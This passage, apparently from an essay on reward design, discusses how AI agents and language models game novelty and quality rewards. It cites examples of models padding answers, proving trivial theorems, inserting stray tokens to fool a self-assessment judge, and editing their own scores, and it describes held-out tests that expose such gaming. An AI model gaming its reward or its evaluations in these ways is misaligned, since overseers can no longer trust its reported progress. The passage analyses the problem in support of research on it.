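When the measure of novelty is too crude, the natural solution is to use richer features. Some methods score a model's whole chain of reasoning instead of single tokens, for instance by estimating how often the model has produced similar chains before. Yang and colleagues consider these signals more meaningful, but say it is still unclear whether they reliably capture useful novelty. Richer features also can't help if the agent can edit its score directly.

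Withholding the novelty bonus from wrong answers, as Hu and colleagues do, removes most of the incentive to write gibberish. But if the check covers only the final answer, a model might still earn a larger bonus by adding an irrelevant paragraph to a correct solution. A similar problem could arise in mathematics. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built Fermat, an environment where an agent invents concepts and proves theorems, and used it to study how to score interestingness automatically. Requiring a proof can keep out false theorems, but an agent could still prove any number of trivial ones, so the interestingness score has to exclude those.

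When no program can check the answer, a designer can add a judge, but models can game the judge too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that language models trained directly on their own assessments of their stories began inserting stray non-English tokens. In one sample, a string of symbols interrupts a sentence. The stories also became more repetitive. The small model Qwen3-4B's repetition score, where lower is better, rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after this training. Training with comparisons between pairs of stories and a curriculum instead reduced the score to 7.52.

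These models gamed a quality score, not a novelty score, and the judge wasn't independent of the writer. An outside judge might have noticed the symbols. But Yang and colleagues point out that language models used as judges have their own biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a particular position. They also describe work by Khalaf and colleagues on using an imperfect score to choose among a model's answers. As the selection gets stricter, the true quality of the chosen answers rises and then falls. A judge may therefore be useful only up to a point, which the designer has to find by measuring quality in some other way.

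Yang and colleagues observe that each reward term added to correct the first one gives the model something new to exploit. A penalty for gibberish, for example, needs a measure of gibberish, which the model can also learn to satisfy.

Testing an agent on something that never affects its reward avoids this difficulty, although it detects gaming without preventing it. Bhaskara and Wang's measure of error on the learnable cells, for example, exposed the false progress of the agent rewarded for one-step improvement. A similar test would reveal an agent that had spent its time relearning old material or decrypting zeros, provided that someone other than the agent chose the questions. If the designer rewarded the agent for its test results, the agent could game the test too.
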